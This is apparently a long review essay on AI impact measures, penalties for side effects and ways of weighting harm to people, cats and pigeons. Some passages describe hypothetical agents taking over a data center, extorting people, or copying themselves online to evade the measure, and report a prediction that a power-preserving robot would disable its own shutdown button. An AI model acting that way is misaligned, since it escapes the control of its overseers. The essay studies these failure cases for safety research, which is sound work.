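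Shah believed that the three requirements conflict, but said he hadn't given an argument strong enough that everyone should believe it. Turner warned that people easily mistake "I don't see how to do this" for "it can't be done", and noted that he was one person who had worked on AUP for two months. Shah then put his view more carefully, saying he wanted anyone who proposed an impact measure to explain why the argument didn't apply to it.

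Turner's best candidate for such an explanation was approval. People may switch off an agent that does things they dislike, so AUP makes the agent somewhat sensitive to their values even though nobody has entered those values into the formula. Shah welcomed this effect but thought it counted against calling AUP objective. If it were the main reason AUP worked, he would regard AUP as a way of learning values. He also noted that the effect covers little of what people want. For example, an agent may know that people would like it to deflect an asteroid, and the penalty may still keep it from doing so.

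By May 2021, Krakovna largely sided with Shah. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked her about a butterfly that flaps its wings and changes all the weather a year later, and about an agent that deliberately sends a hurricane to an important city. Both change a great deal, so he wondered what could distinguish them other than people caring about one and not the other. Krakovna said it is probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both value-agnostic and useful. She retold the bucket story, though she wasn't sure how much she liked it as an example. Preferences could enter through the description of the world, the weights on different options, or both.

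Krakovna was not very certain, but she thought an impact measure might still have an advantage over simply teaching the agent what people value, because it might be easier to interpret. If a separate part of the reward function specifies low impact, people can more easily see what the agent has learned and why it avoids certain actions. That is a much smaller advantage than the one originally hoped for, which was to avoid the need for human values altogether.

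### Some preferences but not all

In 2019, Armstrong argued that a low-impact agent needs some human preferences, but far fewer than an agent that is supposed to bring about a good world. He reasoned that people disagree enormously about morality but much less about what a low-impact agent should do. People of nearly any political or cultural persuasion would tell it not to smash vases needlessly and to ignore the convection currents in the room.

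Holtman's example is less favorable to this position than the vase. Most people presumably agree that the agent shouldn't hit anyone if it can avoid it, and majorities in the surveys put humans before animals. They agree much less on how much each harm should count. Many children would save several dogs rather than one person, and cat owners disagree with British law even about whether a driver must stop for a cat. The preferences that nearly everyone shares may be enough to determine what the agent should avoid, but not how many pigeons should count as much as one cat.

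In later writing, Armstrong looked for a more "semantic" approach, in which the agent learns from its surroundings what normally happens and tries not to disturb it. The danger is that an AI surgeon far better than any human might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level. Cancer patients whose treatment succeeds tend to recover and live longer, but they also complain of pain and pay more taxes. An agent that has learned only what is typical of these patients can't tell which features to preserve, so someone has to tell it that less pain is fine. This is information about human preferences, though it is far from everything the patient cares about.

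Two years after the bucket example, Armstrong had become more pessimistic about how much of human preferences a designer could leave out. He argued that a superintelligent AI affects the world whatever it does, so every decision involves a tradeoff between effects. If its work slightly unbalanced the Earth, for example, the orbits of the planets would shift noticeably within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison, so an agent that counted only physical change might do it if that helped correct the orbits. Armstrong now thought the AI would need so much of human preferences to make such tradeoffs acceptably that very little would remain to be added for full alignment.

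Shah agreed that "large" and "dangerous" depend on human values but called this a very weak conclusion. He argued that any superintelligent AI will know a good deal about human values, and that the language model GPT-3 already did. He saw no reason to conclude that designers must build in all human values. An AI that is unsure which of two outcomes people would prefer can explain the consequences and ask, as a well-motivated personal assistant would.

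Others also tried to defend the distinction between using some human preferences and using all of them. One suggested that an AI could get a decent idea of what people widely regard as uncontroversial by watching many videos. More complicated norms would require more videos, but getting the AI to follow them would be no harder. Another thought it might be easier to recognize that an effect is morally neutral than to recognize an improvement. Armstrong answered that an apparently neutral act often has both good and bad effects, and the AI has to know the value of each to judge whether they balance.

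Shah's assistant is a good model for much ordinary work, where a robot can stop and ask whose bucket it is. It is less useful for a car that has a second to choose between hitting a cat and hitting two pigeons. Such an agent must either have weights for these harms beforehand or follow a simple rule that somebody chose for it.

### Preventing power-seeking without ranking victims

In his 2020 reply to Holtman, Turner avoided most of this argument by separating ordinary side effects from catastrophic power-seeking. He expected an impact measure to prevent catastrophic power-seeking without any information about cats and pigeons.

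Turner gave part of his reasoning in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), where he argued that people judge an event's importance by how it affects their ability to get what they want, rather than by how much it changes the physical world. Losing one's keys can therefore matter more than a vast change among distant stars. By this account, the robot has a large impact on the widow when it kicks her bucket, but none on a stranger who watches. But he meant this as a description of human intuitions, not as something an AI should calculate.

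For the AI itself, he asked instead why an agent with goals would have an incentive to harm people on a huge scale, and whether the same incentive would lead it to harm imaginary creatures that only want to hoard pebbles. An agent that takes all the resources on a planet harms both people and pebble-hoarders, though they want entirely different things. A penalty on gaining power could therefore protect both without information about either.

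A reader objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to know whether an action had a high impact on people. The reader thought an AI without this understanding would either do nothing or make many mistakes, and wasn't sure what Turner's theory would add if the AI had it. Another reader replied that small errors are less dangerous in auxiliary goals than in the goal the agent maximizes, so a penalty might work with imperfect knowledge of values. Turner agreed, but said the approach he considered most promising wouldn't require learning values at all.

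It is a separate question whether the penalty would still leave the agent useful. Turner had said that nobody had yet found a goal that an agent under AUP could not pursue in some low-impact way, and that AUP only rules out certain methods. Shah tentatively suggested one: designing a robot to care for elderly people. He suspected that if AUP allowed an agent to do that, it would also allow some other goal and plan that caused a catastrophe. One of his reasons was that the design might help people build a dangerous AI. Turner replied that he wasn't claiming AUP was already safe for highly capable AI, only that nobody should call its remaining problems impossible to fix.

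The disagreement depends on how much ordinary engineering changes the agent's attainable values compared with a harmful shortcut. Suppose ordinary engineering on the care robot earns the agent 5 points, taking over a data center to do the work faster earns 10, and doing nothing earns 0. The takeover changes the agent's attainable values by 38, and the engineering changes them by 10 because the agent gains new tools. As before, the designer multiplies these changes by λ and subtracts the result from the points. The agent then chooses ordinary engineering for any λ between about 0.18 and 0.5. But if the engineering changes the attainable values by 20, no λ makes the agent choose it. The agent takes over the data center when λ is below about 0.26 and does nothing when λ is higher.

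This calculation doesn't use weights for cats or pigeons. Turner's claim holds if the projects people want give an agent far less power than a takeover does. If they don't, the designer needs a way to tell welcome gains in power from unwelcome ones. That requires knowing what people want, but still doesn't require ranking victims.

Other participants looked for catastrophes that an AUP agent might cause without gaining much power. One imagined an agent that extorts a small group of people and forces them to keep quiet. Turner answered that the agent would have to be extremely sure of keeping the secret, since people would otherwise switch it off, and that AUP also penalizes whatever power it gains by extortion. Another imagined an agent that releases a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy quietly takes over resources that nobody else is using and keeps the impact measure from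 registering any change. Turner replied that releasing the copy would change what the agent could attain, because it changes which resources are available.

A participant also objected that the disaster may never appear as one large action. AI systems might make the world change faster and faster until people have to rely on them for everything and can no longer choose where they are going. People would also want AI to help them get out of that situation, such as by negotiating agreements and improving institutions, and this help would have large effects too. The participant couldn't see in what sense the terrible outcomes have a higher objective impact than the intended ones. Turner thought that limiting each agent's impact would at least slow things down. He added that a good measure should keep many such agents from having more impact together than the sum of their individual allowances.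 He hoped AUP had this property but had not shown that it did.

In a later comment under the same post, Turner acknowledged that the formal definitions "aren't quite right enough to use as an explicit objective", because researchers were still confused about related questions about agency. AUP tries to avoid this problem by penalizing behavior that would catastrophically disempower people. Turner wrote that an agent that avoided such behavior would leave people able to get what they want, though it wouldn't go out of its way to help them.

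## Counting the options of those who are harmed

An agent that kills a pedestrian takes away everything she could do, but it may still be able to do nearly everything it could do before. RR and AUP register her death only through changes in the agent's own abilities. Several researchers have instead proposed looking at what other individuals can still do. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues illustrated the difference with a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can still get the object down, but shorter people may not be able to.

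A person can do far more than a pigeon, so counting the options of those who are harmed might seem to rank harm to people above harm to pigeons without anyone having to specify that ranking.

### Goals that others can no longer reach

Klassen and colleagues work in symbolic planning, where a program describes the world as a list of true or false facts and searches for a series of actions that makes its goal true. The designer lists pairs, each made up of an agent and a goal that agent might pursue later. A plan has a "goal side effect" if the agent could have achieved the goal before the robot carried out the plan but can't afterwards. The plan's score is

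score = Σ w(G, i) · [agent i can no longer achieve goal G]

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight of the pair. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest score.

In one of Klassen and colleagues' test worlds, a robot truck has to reach a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, which no animal can then enter. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. With every weight at 1, the direct route scores 3 because it blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and its best plan blocks only one goal. They also tried a planner that changes as few facts as possible. It reduced unrequested changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. Considering the animals' goals took the planner 38 seconds instead of half a second.

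The animals count here even though the truck has no use for them. But the beaver counts twice as much as the raccoon only because the designer listed two goals for it. Killing an animal would block all of its listed goals, so a person with ten listed goals would count as much as five beavers. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a weight could also reflect the probability that the next agent to act will be i with goal G. That requires no judgment about anyone's worth, but it could favor pigeons over people in a city square, where the next agent to act may well be a pigeon.

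### Giving the agent a share in others' rewards

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. When the acting agent finishes its task and leaves the world in state s′, it receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · E[Vᵢ(s′)]

Here r₁ is its own task reward, and Vᵢ(s′) is the reward agent i can expect to collect from state s′ on. E averages over the different things agent i might want. The "caring coefficient" αᵢ sets how much agent i counts.

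In one experiment, two agents share a workshop with one key, and each needs the key to build a box. The researchers used a version of the formula for agents that act at the same time and varied the first agent's caring coefficient for the second.

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
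| Between 0.011 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Even a very small coefficient makes the agent give up 1 point to save the other agent 90 points. A large coefficient can have unwelcome effects. In another example, an agent can reach an exit faster by walking through somebody's garden, but the owner then loses 20 points. With a coefficient of 0, the agent walks through the garden, and with 1 it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

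For Holtman's car, the caring coefficients would be value weights attached to individuals. They would also have to correct for scale because, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge, agents may gain rewards at very different scales. If a pigeon gets 1,000 points for a good day and a person gets 10, equal coefficients make the pigeon count a hundred times as much. The designer also has to assign a value to being dead. In the workshop every step costs a point, so if a dead agent's value were 0, killing the second agent would count as a benefit to it.

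*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) uses the robot's own rewards to estimate how well off another agent is, so the other agent's rewards don't have to be specified. The robot first learns Q-values from its own rewards. It then constructs an imagined state in which it has swapped places with the other agent, and takes its own best Q-value there as the estimate. Finally, it averages this estimate with its own Q-value, weighted by a selfishness parameter.

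They tested this with a robot and a cat that wandered at random through a room. The robot earned a point for each step it kept operating. In a collision, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. A selfish robot learned to harm the cat, which removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots took longer to learn, but eventually survived without harming the cat.

The robot avoids hitting the cat because a collision would be bad for a robot in the cat's position. It would therefore value a person or a pigeon in that position about as much. Bussmann and colleagues point out that some of the robot's rewards don't apply to other creatures, since plugging into a wall may be good for a robot but not for a cat.

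### One player or several

This work also came up in the comments on Krakovna's post, published under the name Vika. When Holtman asked for models with more than one player, Turner linked to a paper about an AI that models the power of others. Holtman described the paper as a modification of deep Q-learning with a battery-collecting world and a measure of equality. That description fits the study by Bussmann and colleagues.

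In that world, a robot and a human collect nine batteries. The first battery is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, and each further one is worth 0.1 less to the same collector. The researchers measured how fairly the two had shared:

equality = 2 · min(robot's reward, human's reward) / (robot's reward + human's reward)

If the robot takes five batteries and the human four, they earn 4.0 and 3.4 points, and equality is 6.8/7.4, or 0.92. If the robot takes all nine, equality is 0. The most equal results came from a robot that gave the human's interests the same weight as its own.

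Holtman was interested in this measure because only the researchers use it, not the robot. He thought an important challenge was to generalize such measures, each made for one toy world, to any model of the world. He rarely saw anyone attempt this, and suspected that the difficult mathematics was only part of the reason. He disliked that the paper changed the learning algorithm, and preferred extending the reward function, which he expected to carry over better to other algorithms. A year later, *Be Considerate* took that approach.

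Turner's minimal design, which limits only the agent's own power, may be enough to prevent power-seeking. But it can't account for what the pedestrian loses, because the model doesn't represent her abilities. Anyone who wants the victims' own losses to count in the choice between a human, cats and pigeons will therefore find it hard to avoid adding more players to the model, as Holtman requests.

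### A general measure of human power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have since proposed a measure much like the one Holtman wanted. They introduced it in Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and revised it in Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their robot doesn't try to find out what anyone actually wants. It considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, and estimates the discounted probability C that the person would attain each one. In the 2026 version, with an exponent they consider natural, the power of person h is

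I(h) = log₂ Σ C²

A person who can reliably attain any one of k goals has log₂ k bits of power, so a choice between two outcomes is worth one bit. The robot then combines the power of everyone in the population:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I(h))

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the robot dislikes inequality. With ξ at 1, each person contributes 1 divided by their number of options, and the robot tries to keep the total low. Reducing someone from two options to one, which leaves them no choice, raises the total by 1/2. Giving any number of extra options to another person who has two lowers it by less than 1/2, so it can never make up for the loss. Trades between people with many options are easier. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the robot may take one option from a person if it gives two to someone with the same number of options, or five to someone with twice as many.

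In a test of the 2025 version, a locked door separated a human from the rest of a small grid. The robot had no information about where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The measure can therefore lead to helpful behavior in a simple case, but the robot had only one human to consider and nobody to harm.

An agent built to preserve people's power won't necessarily give up its own. In their 2026 analysis, Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would otherwise permanently lose its help. They also expect that it might gain more power than the people it assists, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. Turner's design was meant to prevent that kind of gain.

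### Testing the measure on six victims

Heitzig and Potham include only humans in the population. To see whether a ranking appears without the designer supplying one, suppose the designer includes animals on the same terms. The figures below are invented and reuse the earlier counts of 1,024 conditions for a person, 32 for a cat and 8 for a pigeon. Options are the outcomes each individual can soon bring about. ξ is 1, and a dead individual has one outcome left. The entries show how much each harm adds to the total that the robot tries to keep low. The last column adds up the yearly losses over the life the victim would have had.

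| Victim | Options | Loses half their options | Dies | Dies, over remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.4 (80 years) |
| Severely disabled adult | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 (40 years) |
| Another adult | 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 40 (40 years) |
| Powerful official | about a million | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 30 (30 years) |
| Pet cat | 32 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 9.7 (10 years) |
| Wild pigeon | 8 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 2.6 (3 years) |

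The pigeon's death counts for more than the infant's or the disabled adult's, because the pigeon can do more than they can. The deaths of two pigeons together count for more than the death of any one person. Raising ξ pushes all the figures for death toward 1 but doesn't change their order. The official's death counts in full. Heitzig and Potham deliberately give the very powerful almost no weight, but this affects only smaller losses, such as losing half of one's options.

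When the calculation looks further ahead, the humans score highest, mainly because they live longer. The infant gains the most, because the calculation assumes it will have 1,024 options from the age of five. But a disabled adult with only five years to live would score 2.5, just below the pigeon. A tortoise with 60 years to live and the same eight options as the pigeon would score 52.5, more than the ordinary adult. The calculation also ranks people by age and physical condition, which the German rules for automated vehicles prohibit.

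If the population contains only humans, as Heitzig and Potham intend, an animal matters only for the goals people can attain with it. Suppose half of a cat owner's 1,024 attainable goals require the cat to be alive. The cat's death would then add 1/1,024 to the total, and the owner's death would add 1,023/1,024, so one person counts as much as 1,023 cats with different owners. This ratio depends entirely on how many goals the designer allows for, so it doesn't really settle Holtman's question. With about a million goals per person, one person would count as much as about a million cats.

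A wild pigeon fares much worse than the cat. In the 2025 version, a person's goals are mutually exclusive outcomes, and the person's power falls when chance decides between them. Suppose a pigeon is equally likely to end up on a roof or on the road, nobody can influence it, and people's possible goals specify where it is. Its movements then reduce everyone's power by one bit. Killing the pigeon restores that bit by removing the uncertainty, so the robot has a reason to run it over.

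### Who counts, and how to add up the losses

Heitzig and Potham describe the information in their measure as mostly structural, meaning it concerns what can happen in the world and not what things mean. In the 2025 paper they name the parameters for habits and social norms as the main exception. But the robot also needs to know who belongs in the population, and both papers acknowledge that deciding who counts as human may cause difficulties. If the designer also removed the dead from the population, every death would take a positive number out of the total, and killing people would look like an improvement.

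The other methods leave the same decision to the designer. Bussmann and colleagues hand-coded the part that locates the other agent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues would let an agent consider passive or reactive processes such as waterways, so a river could have a caring coefficient. They assume the agent already has a probability distribution over what others value. They suggest this could be obtained by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but did not attempt it.

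Even after the designer has decided who counts and what they value, the rule for combining their losses can still change what the agent does. In an example from *Be Considerate*, several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each has to walk to where the last one left it. An agent that maximizes the average moves the doll closer to most of the others. If it considers only the worst case, it minimizes the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it gets no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

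Suppose Holtman's car follows a rule that protects whoever is worst off, and that every living individual has a positive value and every dead one has a value of 0. At least one individual dies whichever way the car steers, so the lowest value is always 0 and the rule treats killing one pigeon and killing ten people as equally bad. Caring coefficients can't correct this, because a dead individual's value stays at 0 whatever the coefficient.

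## Learning value weights from the world and from people

A penalty that adds up losses can distinguish one dead pigeon from ten dead people if something assigns different weights to their lives. Both option-loss penalties can include such weights.

### Where the weights go

RR multiplies the loss of every state by the same factor, 1/|S|. A designer can replace that factor with a value weight wₛ for each state:

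d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = Σₛ wₛ · max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

In AUP, the weights belong to the auxiliary goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

A world with one human, one cat and one pigeon, each either alive or dead, has eight possible states. If all the states have equal weight, undiscounted RR gives a penalty of 0.5 for any single death. If somebody values the human at 100, the cat at 5 and the pigeon at 1, we could weight each state by the total value of everyone alive in it. This puts the deaths in the right order, but the penalty for the human's death is less than twice the penalty for the pigeon's, because the pigeon's death also makes half of the states in which the human is alive unreachable.

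The designer does better with a stranger choice, giving weight only to the three states with a single survivor: 100 if the survivor is the human, 5 if it is the cat, and 1 if it is the pigeon. Killing the human then makes only the state weighted 100 unreachable. The agent has no reason to bring about a world with one survivor, because the penalty depends only on whether it still could. The table shows the penalties with the weights scaled to add up to 1.

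| Victim | Equal weights | States weighted by everyone alive | Only single-survivor states weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.943 |
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.047 |
| Pigeon | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.009 |

AUP produces the last column with three auxiliary goals, weighted 100 for the human, 5 for the cat and 1 for the pigeon. Each goal is worth 1 point if that individual is alive at the end. If each additional animal gets its own state or goal, the designer's weights make one human count as much as 20 cats or 100 pigeons.

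Changing the scale of the whole penalty can't replace the weights. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) imagine an AI agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions give the same output, but one releases 5 tons of poison and the other 8 tons of oxygen. If every ton counts equally, the agent prefers the reaction that releases poison at any scale that lets the plant run. With a weight of 1 for a ton of poison and 0.01 for a ton of oxygen, the penalties are 5 and 0.08, and the agent chooses the reaction that releases oxygen. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans agree that a weighted sum can include such values, but consider how to specify them "still an open problem".

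### Inferring preferences from a room

Krakovna hoped that an agent could learn what it needs from the way people have arranged the world, using the method in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019). When a robot enters a room, somebody has usually been living there and has arranged it to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of the floor, that person has probably been walking around it.

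The robot sees only one state, s₀, but it knows how the world works. It also has a list of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and it assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of them. It finds the weights θ as follows:

1. It starts with trial weights and works out how Alice would behave if they were right. It assumes that she nearly always takes an action that is much better for her than the alternatives, but chooses almost at random between similar ones.
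2. It considers every history of T steps that could have ended in s₀ and adds up their probabilities: p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ).
3. It adjusts the weights to make s₀ more probable, with a prior assumption that favors small weights, and repeats the calculation.
4. It adds the inferred reward to the reward for its own task, and a parameter λ sets the balance between them.

An example with invented figures shows why an intact vase is informative. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally long routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives all ten crossings with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. If she would lose 3 points by breaking it, she avoids it each time with a probability of e³/(e³ + 1), or about 0.953, and it survives all ten crossings with a probability of 0.62. The robot is therefore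 about 630 times as likely to find an intact vase if Alice cares about it.

The robot can learn little from the same room about whether Alice likes carpets, because the room looks the same whether or not she has walked on them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a carpet that would show wear if people walked on it. If the carpet lies on a possible route but is still pristine, people must have avoided it, and the robot can infer that it should too.

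In the vase test, the robot's task reward was only for reaching a purple door, and the shortest path to the door went through the vase. The robot inferred a negative weight for broken vases and walked around the vase. An agent with unweighted RR also avoided it. Another test had a toy train that stopped if it ran for ten steps without a new battery. Alice had started with two batteries, and when the robot arrived, one was gone and the train was running. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run, so it delivered the remaining battery even when its task reward was only for reaching the door. The RR agent treated using up a battery as a side effect and let the train stop.

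But RR did better in a room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She never had a chance to break it, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. Shah and colleagues' robot gave broken vases almost no weight and walked through the vase, while the RR agent went around it. When they didn't tell their robot where Alice had started, it also considered starting points from which she would have passed the vase, and it left the vase intact.

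The inference is only as good as the robot's knowledge of how the world works. Shah gave the example of a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself. It therefore concludes that Alice wants dusty vases. He also imagined a robot that arrives the day before Alice moves house and infers that she likes having boxes everywhere.

### A version with neural networks

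Checking every possible history is feasible only in very small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) trains neural networks to simulate backward from the observed state. One network predicts the last action, and another predicts the state before it. The algorithm then simulates forward from the reconstructed past, using its current estimate of what the person wants. If it wrongly estimates that she wants to break the vase, the vase is broken in the forward simulation but intact in the backward one, so the algorithm shifts the weights toward intact vases. Another network learns the features by compressing states into a few numbers.

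They tested this on simulated bodies with moving joints. The algorithm learned to balance a two-legged "cheetah" on its front leg from a single snapshot of that pose, although the cheetah sometimes fell over. With ten snapshots of a cheetah running forward, it scored 6,917 points, about half the 13,236 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewarded similarity to the average snapshot, scored 6,245. The simpler method did far better than the algorithm at running backward, but it couldn't reproduce the balancing.

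These results support part of Krakovna's hope, since nobody specified which features of a running cheetah matter. But when Lindner and colleagues returned to the rooms with vases and trains, they supplied the features by hand. In the vase room, for example, the doors are just particular locations, and a network would have no way to recognize that they are important. The algorithm also can't work out which features matter from the inferred preferences alone, because a single snapshot contains so little information that the algorithm might reward only that exact state.

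### Cat flaps, roadkill and pest control

A cat flap is good evidence that a household cares about its cat, because few people would otherwise buy one and cut a hole in a door to fit it. A robot that knows what the flap is for can infer that the household wants the cat to come and go safely, and give the cat a substantial weight.

Wild pigeons mostly stay alive without anyone's help, so their presence reveals much less about what people want. Shah and colleagues point out that their method similarly wouldn't infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because people didn't put it there. If the only sign of human effort concerning pigeons is a row of spikes on a ledge, the robot may infer that people want fewer pigeons.

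Roadkill is harder to interpret. In the room with the train, the robot inferred that Alice didn't want batteries, because one was gone. She had only used it up, but the robot could hardly tell a dislike of batteries from a wish to keep the train running. Dead animals beside a road raise the same problem, since the drivers may only have wanted to get home.

Suppose the robot could nevertheless reconstruct every encounter between a driver and somebody on the road. Braking costs the driver c points, hitting the victim costs v points, and the driver brakes with probability p. Under the same model of choice that the robot used for Alice,

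v = c + ln(p / (1 − p))

With c at 1 and invented figures for how often drivers brake, the robot infers these values:

| Victim | Drivers brake | Inferred cost of hitting the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 99.9999% | 14.8 |
| Cat | 99% | 5.6 |
| Pigeon | 50% | 1.0 |

The learned weights are in the right order, but three cats outweigh a person. The model treats every collision as a choice, so a driver who never saw the pedestrian in the dark counts as evidence that pedestrians matter less. A better model would include what the driver could see. Shah warned more generally that an agent can't do better than people unless it has a good model of their mistakes.

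Pest control isn't a mistake in this sense, because somebody deliberately sets the poison. But people may put up with it reluctantly, or stop defending it once they think about it. The state of a town shows only the results of choices, not which choices the residents would still approve of, just as a messy room doesn't show how clean its busy owner would like it to be.

Neighbors also disagree. One household installs a cat flap, and the next puts up a device to keep cats out. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes one person arranged everything, and they think a world shaped by many people will probably require new algorithms.

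### A list of permitted changes

Before AUP, Turner proposed whitelisting, which penalizes the agent for any change from one class of object to another that isn't on a list of permitted changes. This deals directly with Armstrong's example, because the list can include the change from a pigeon on the road to a pigeon in flight and leave out the change from a living pedestrian to a dead one. The designer doesn't need to foresee every possible harm, because changes the designer forgets are penalized by default.

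In Holtman's example, however, none of the three deaths would be on the list. If every unlisted change has the same penalty, the car treats the person, the cat and the pigeon alike, so the designer still needs weights. With 1,000 classes of object, there are 999,000 possible changes from one class to another, too many to weight by hand. Collecting the permitted changes from observation would save work, but a camera beside a busy road would record living cats becoming dead ones. Somebody would have to decide to leave this change off the list even though it happens often.

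### Asking people

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) let an agent change some features of its surroundings freely and ask a supervisor whether it may change others. According to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, the agent picks the questions it learns the most from.

This works well for chairs, because a supervisor either minds the robot moving them or doesn't. In Holtman's example, the car would ask whether it may kill a person, a cat or a pigeon, and the supervisor would refuse all three, which wouldn't tell the car how to rank them. It needs to ask for comparisons instead, such as whether one person's death is worse than the deaths of 50 cats. If the supervisor's exchange rate is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, ten questions are enough to find it, because each answer halves the range. Comparing cats with pigeons takes another ten, and 1,000 kinds of object would take nearly 10,000. Some supervisors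 will say that no number of cats outweighs a person, so no exchange rate can represent their view.

An agent can also learn from feedback after it acts. In Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), the agent learns a separate penalty for side effects, then keeps that penalty as low as it can while staying close to the best performance on its task. It can learn a larger penalty for harming a person than for harming a cat, but how much task reward it may give up doesn't depend on who is in danger. If the limit is 5% and swerving would lose 8%, the agent can't swerve for either of them.

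Feedback doesn't translate directly into weights. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* cites studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot for how well it did compared with their expectations. An owner may therefore punish a careful robot for breaking a cup but let a clumsy robot off. Krakovna and colleagues were unsure how well an agent could learn general caution from human oversight, since this depends on how varied the supervised situations are. For example, an owner who has scolded a robot for chasing cats may never have had a reason to mention hedgehogs.

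Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans suggest combining penalties with feedback. The agent could treat a high penalty as a sign that it should ask for feedback, instead of subtracting the penalty from the reward. This would reduce the number of questions, because the agent could do harmless things without the designer's supervision.

### Whether learned structure still comes from people

Krakovna hoped that unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data, could supply the missing structure without human input. Holtman objected that even a do-not-like button, or a measure of closeness to the existing world, draws on human knowledge.

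We can test his argument by giving the same software to different owners. Suppose two identical robots learn from such buttons, one owned by a pigeon breeder and the other by a baker whose shop is full of pigeon droppings. After a year they treat pigeons differently, and because they started with the same code, the difference must come from their owners and surroundings. Similarly, if a robot that learns from the state of a house gives cats a high weight where there is a cat flap and a low weight where there is cat repellent, it has learned those weights from the residents, even though they answered no questions.

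Shah and colleagues support Holtman's point about the existing world. They consider doing nothing a sensible baseline because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so an agent is more likely to spoil things by acting than by leaving them alone. Even an unweighted penalty therefore benefits from human preferences when the agent works in a real house. Most of the gridworlds researchers use to test RR have no such history, so Shah expected his own method to fail in them.

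Krakovna's claim is stronger if it is about reducing how much people have to specify by hand. Nobody has to write down that vases matter if the robot can work it out from where Alice walks. But the vase experiments required hand-coded features, and Shah wasn't sure whether a good set of features is more like a fact about the world or a value. Some ways of describing the world may seem natural only because people already use them. Armstrong also planned to program the features in advance, then have an agent learn from what normally happens in simulated worlds.

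An agent may well learn to tell cats from pigeons without labels, since they look and move differently, but it can't learn from those differences that a family would mourn the cat. It has to learn that from people's behavior, belongings or words, including the text that language models are trained on. Krakovna may therefore be right that people needn't provide this information specially for the agent, but Holtman is right that it comes from people.

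### Penalties for named abilities

Holtman's own penalty terms make the human contribution explicit. In the general form that Holtman gives for his simulated car factory, the agent's reward is

R(x, x′) = R_P(x, x′) + Σᵢ Cᵢ(Vᵢ(x))

R_P is the reward for making petrol cars as the world goes from x to x′. Vᵢ(x) is the value the agent could achieve if people gave it goal i instead, and Cᵢ turns that value into a penalty. People choose the goals and the penalty functions and can recalibrate both later through the terminal that updates the agent's goals. In the example with electric cars, the penalty is zero unless the value falls below a set level.

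Cᵢ serves the same purpose as a value weight, but it compares the agent's abilities with a fixed floor instead of a baseline. In the factory, Holtman's term therefore penalizes the agent for skipping the maintenance, whereas RR and AUP with an inaction baseline wouldn't, since the machinery for electric cars also breaks if the agent does nothing.

For animals, a floor can be a disadvantage. Suppose the designer adds a goal with a penalty of 1,000 if the family's cat dies. The car then avoids the cat, but it also has a reason to chase off the neighbor's dog and to stop the family from taking a very sick cat to be put down. A floor for a whole group of animals also stops protecting them once their number falls below it. If the penalty applies once fewer than five pigeons are alive, the car can kill the last four without further penalty. The designer could avoid this with a separate term for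 each pigeon or a penalty that rises with each death, but would then have to decide how fast it should rise.

### Whether weights are easier to learn than values in general

Experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn what to avoid more reliably than what to do. They gave their robot wrong information about how long Alice had been in the room. When it overestimated her time there, it still correctly inferred what not to break, since a vase that survives for longer is even better evidence of care. But it became worse at inferring that she wanted it to pick apples, because collecting only two apples in 100 steps would suggest she didn't want them much.

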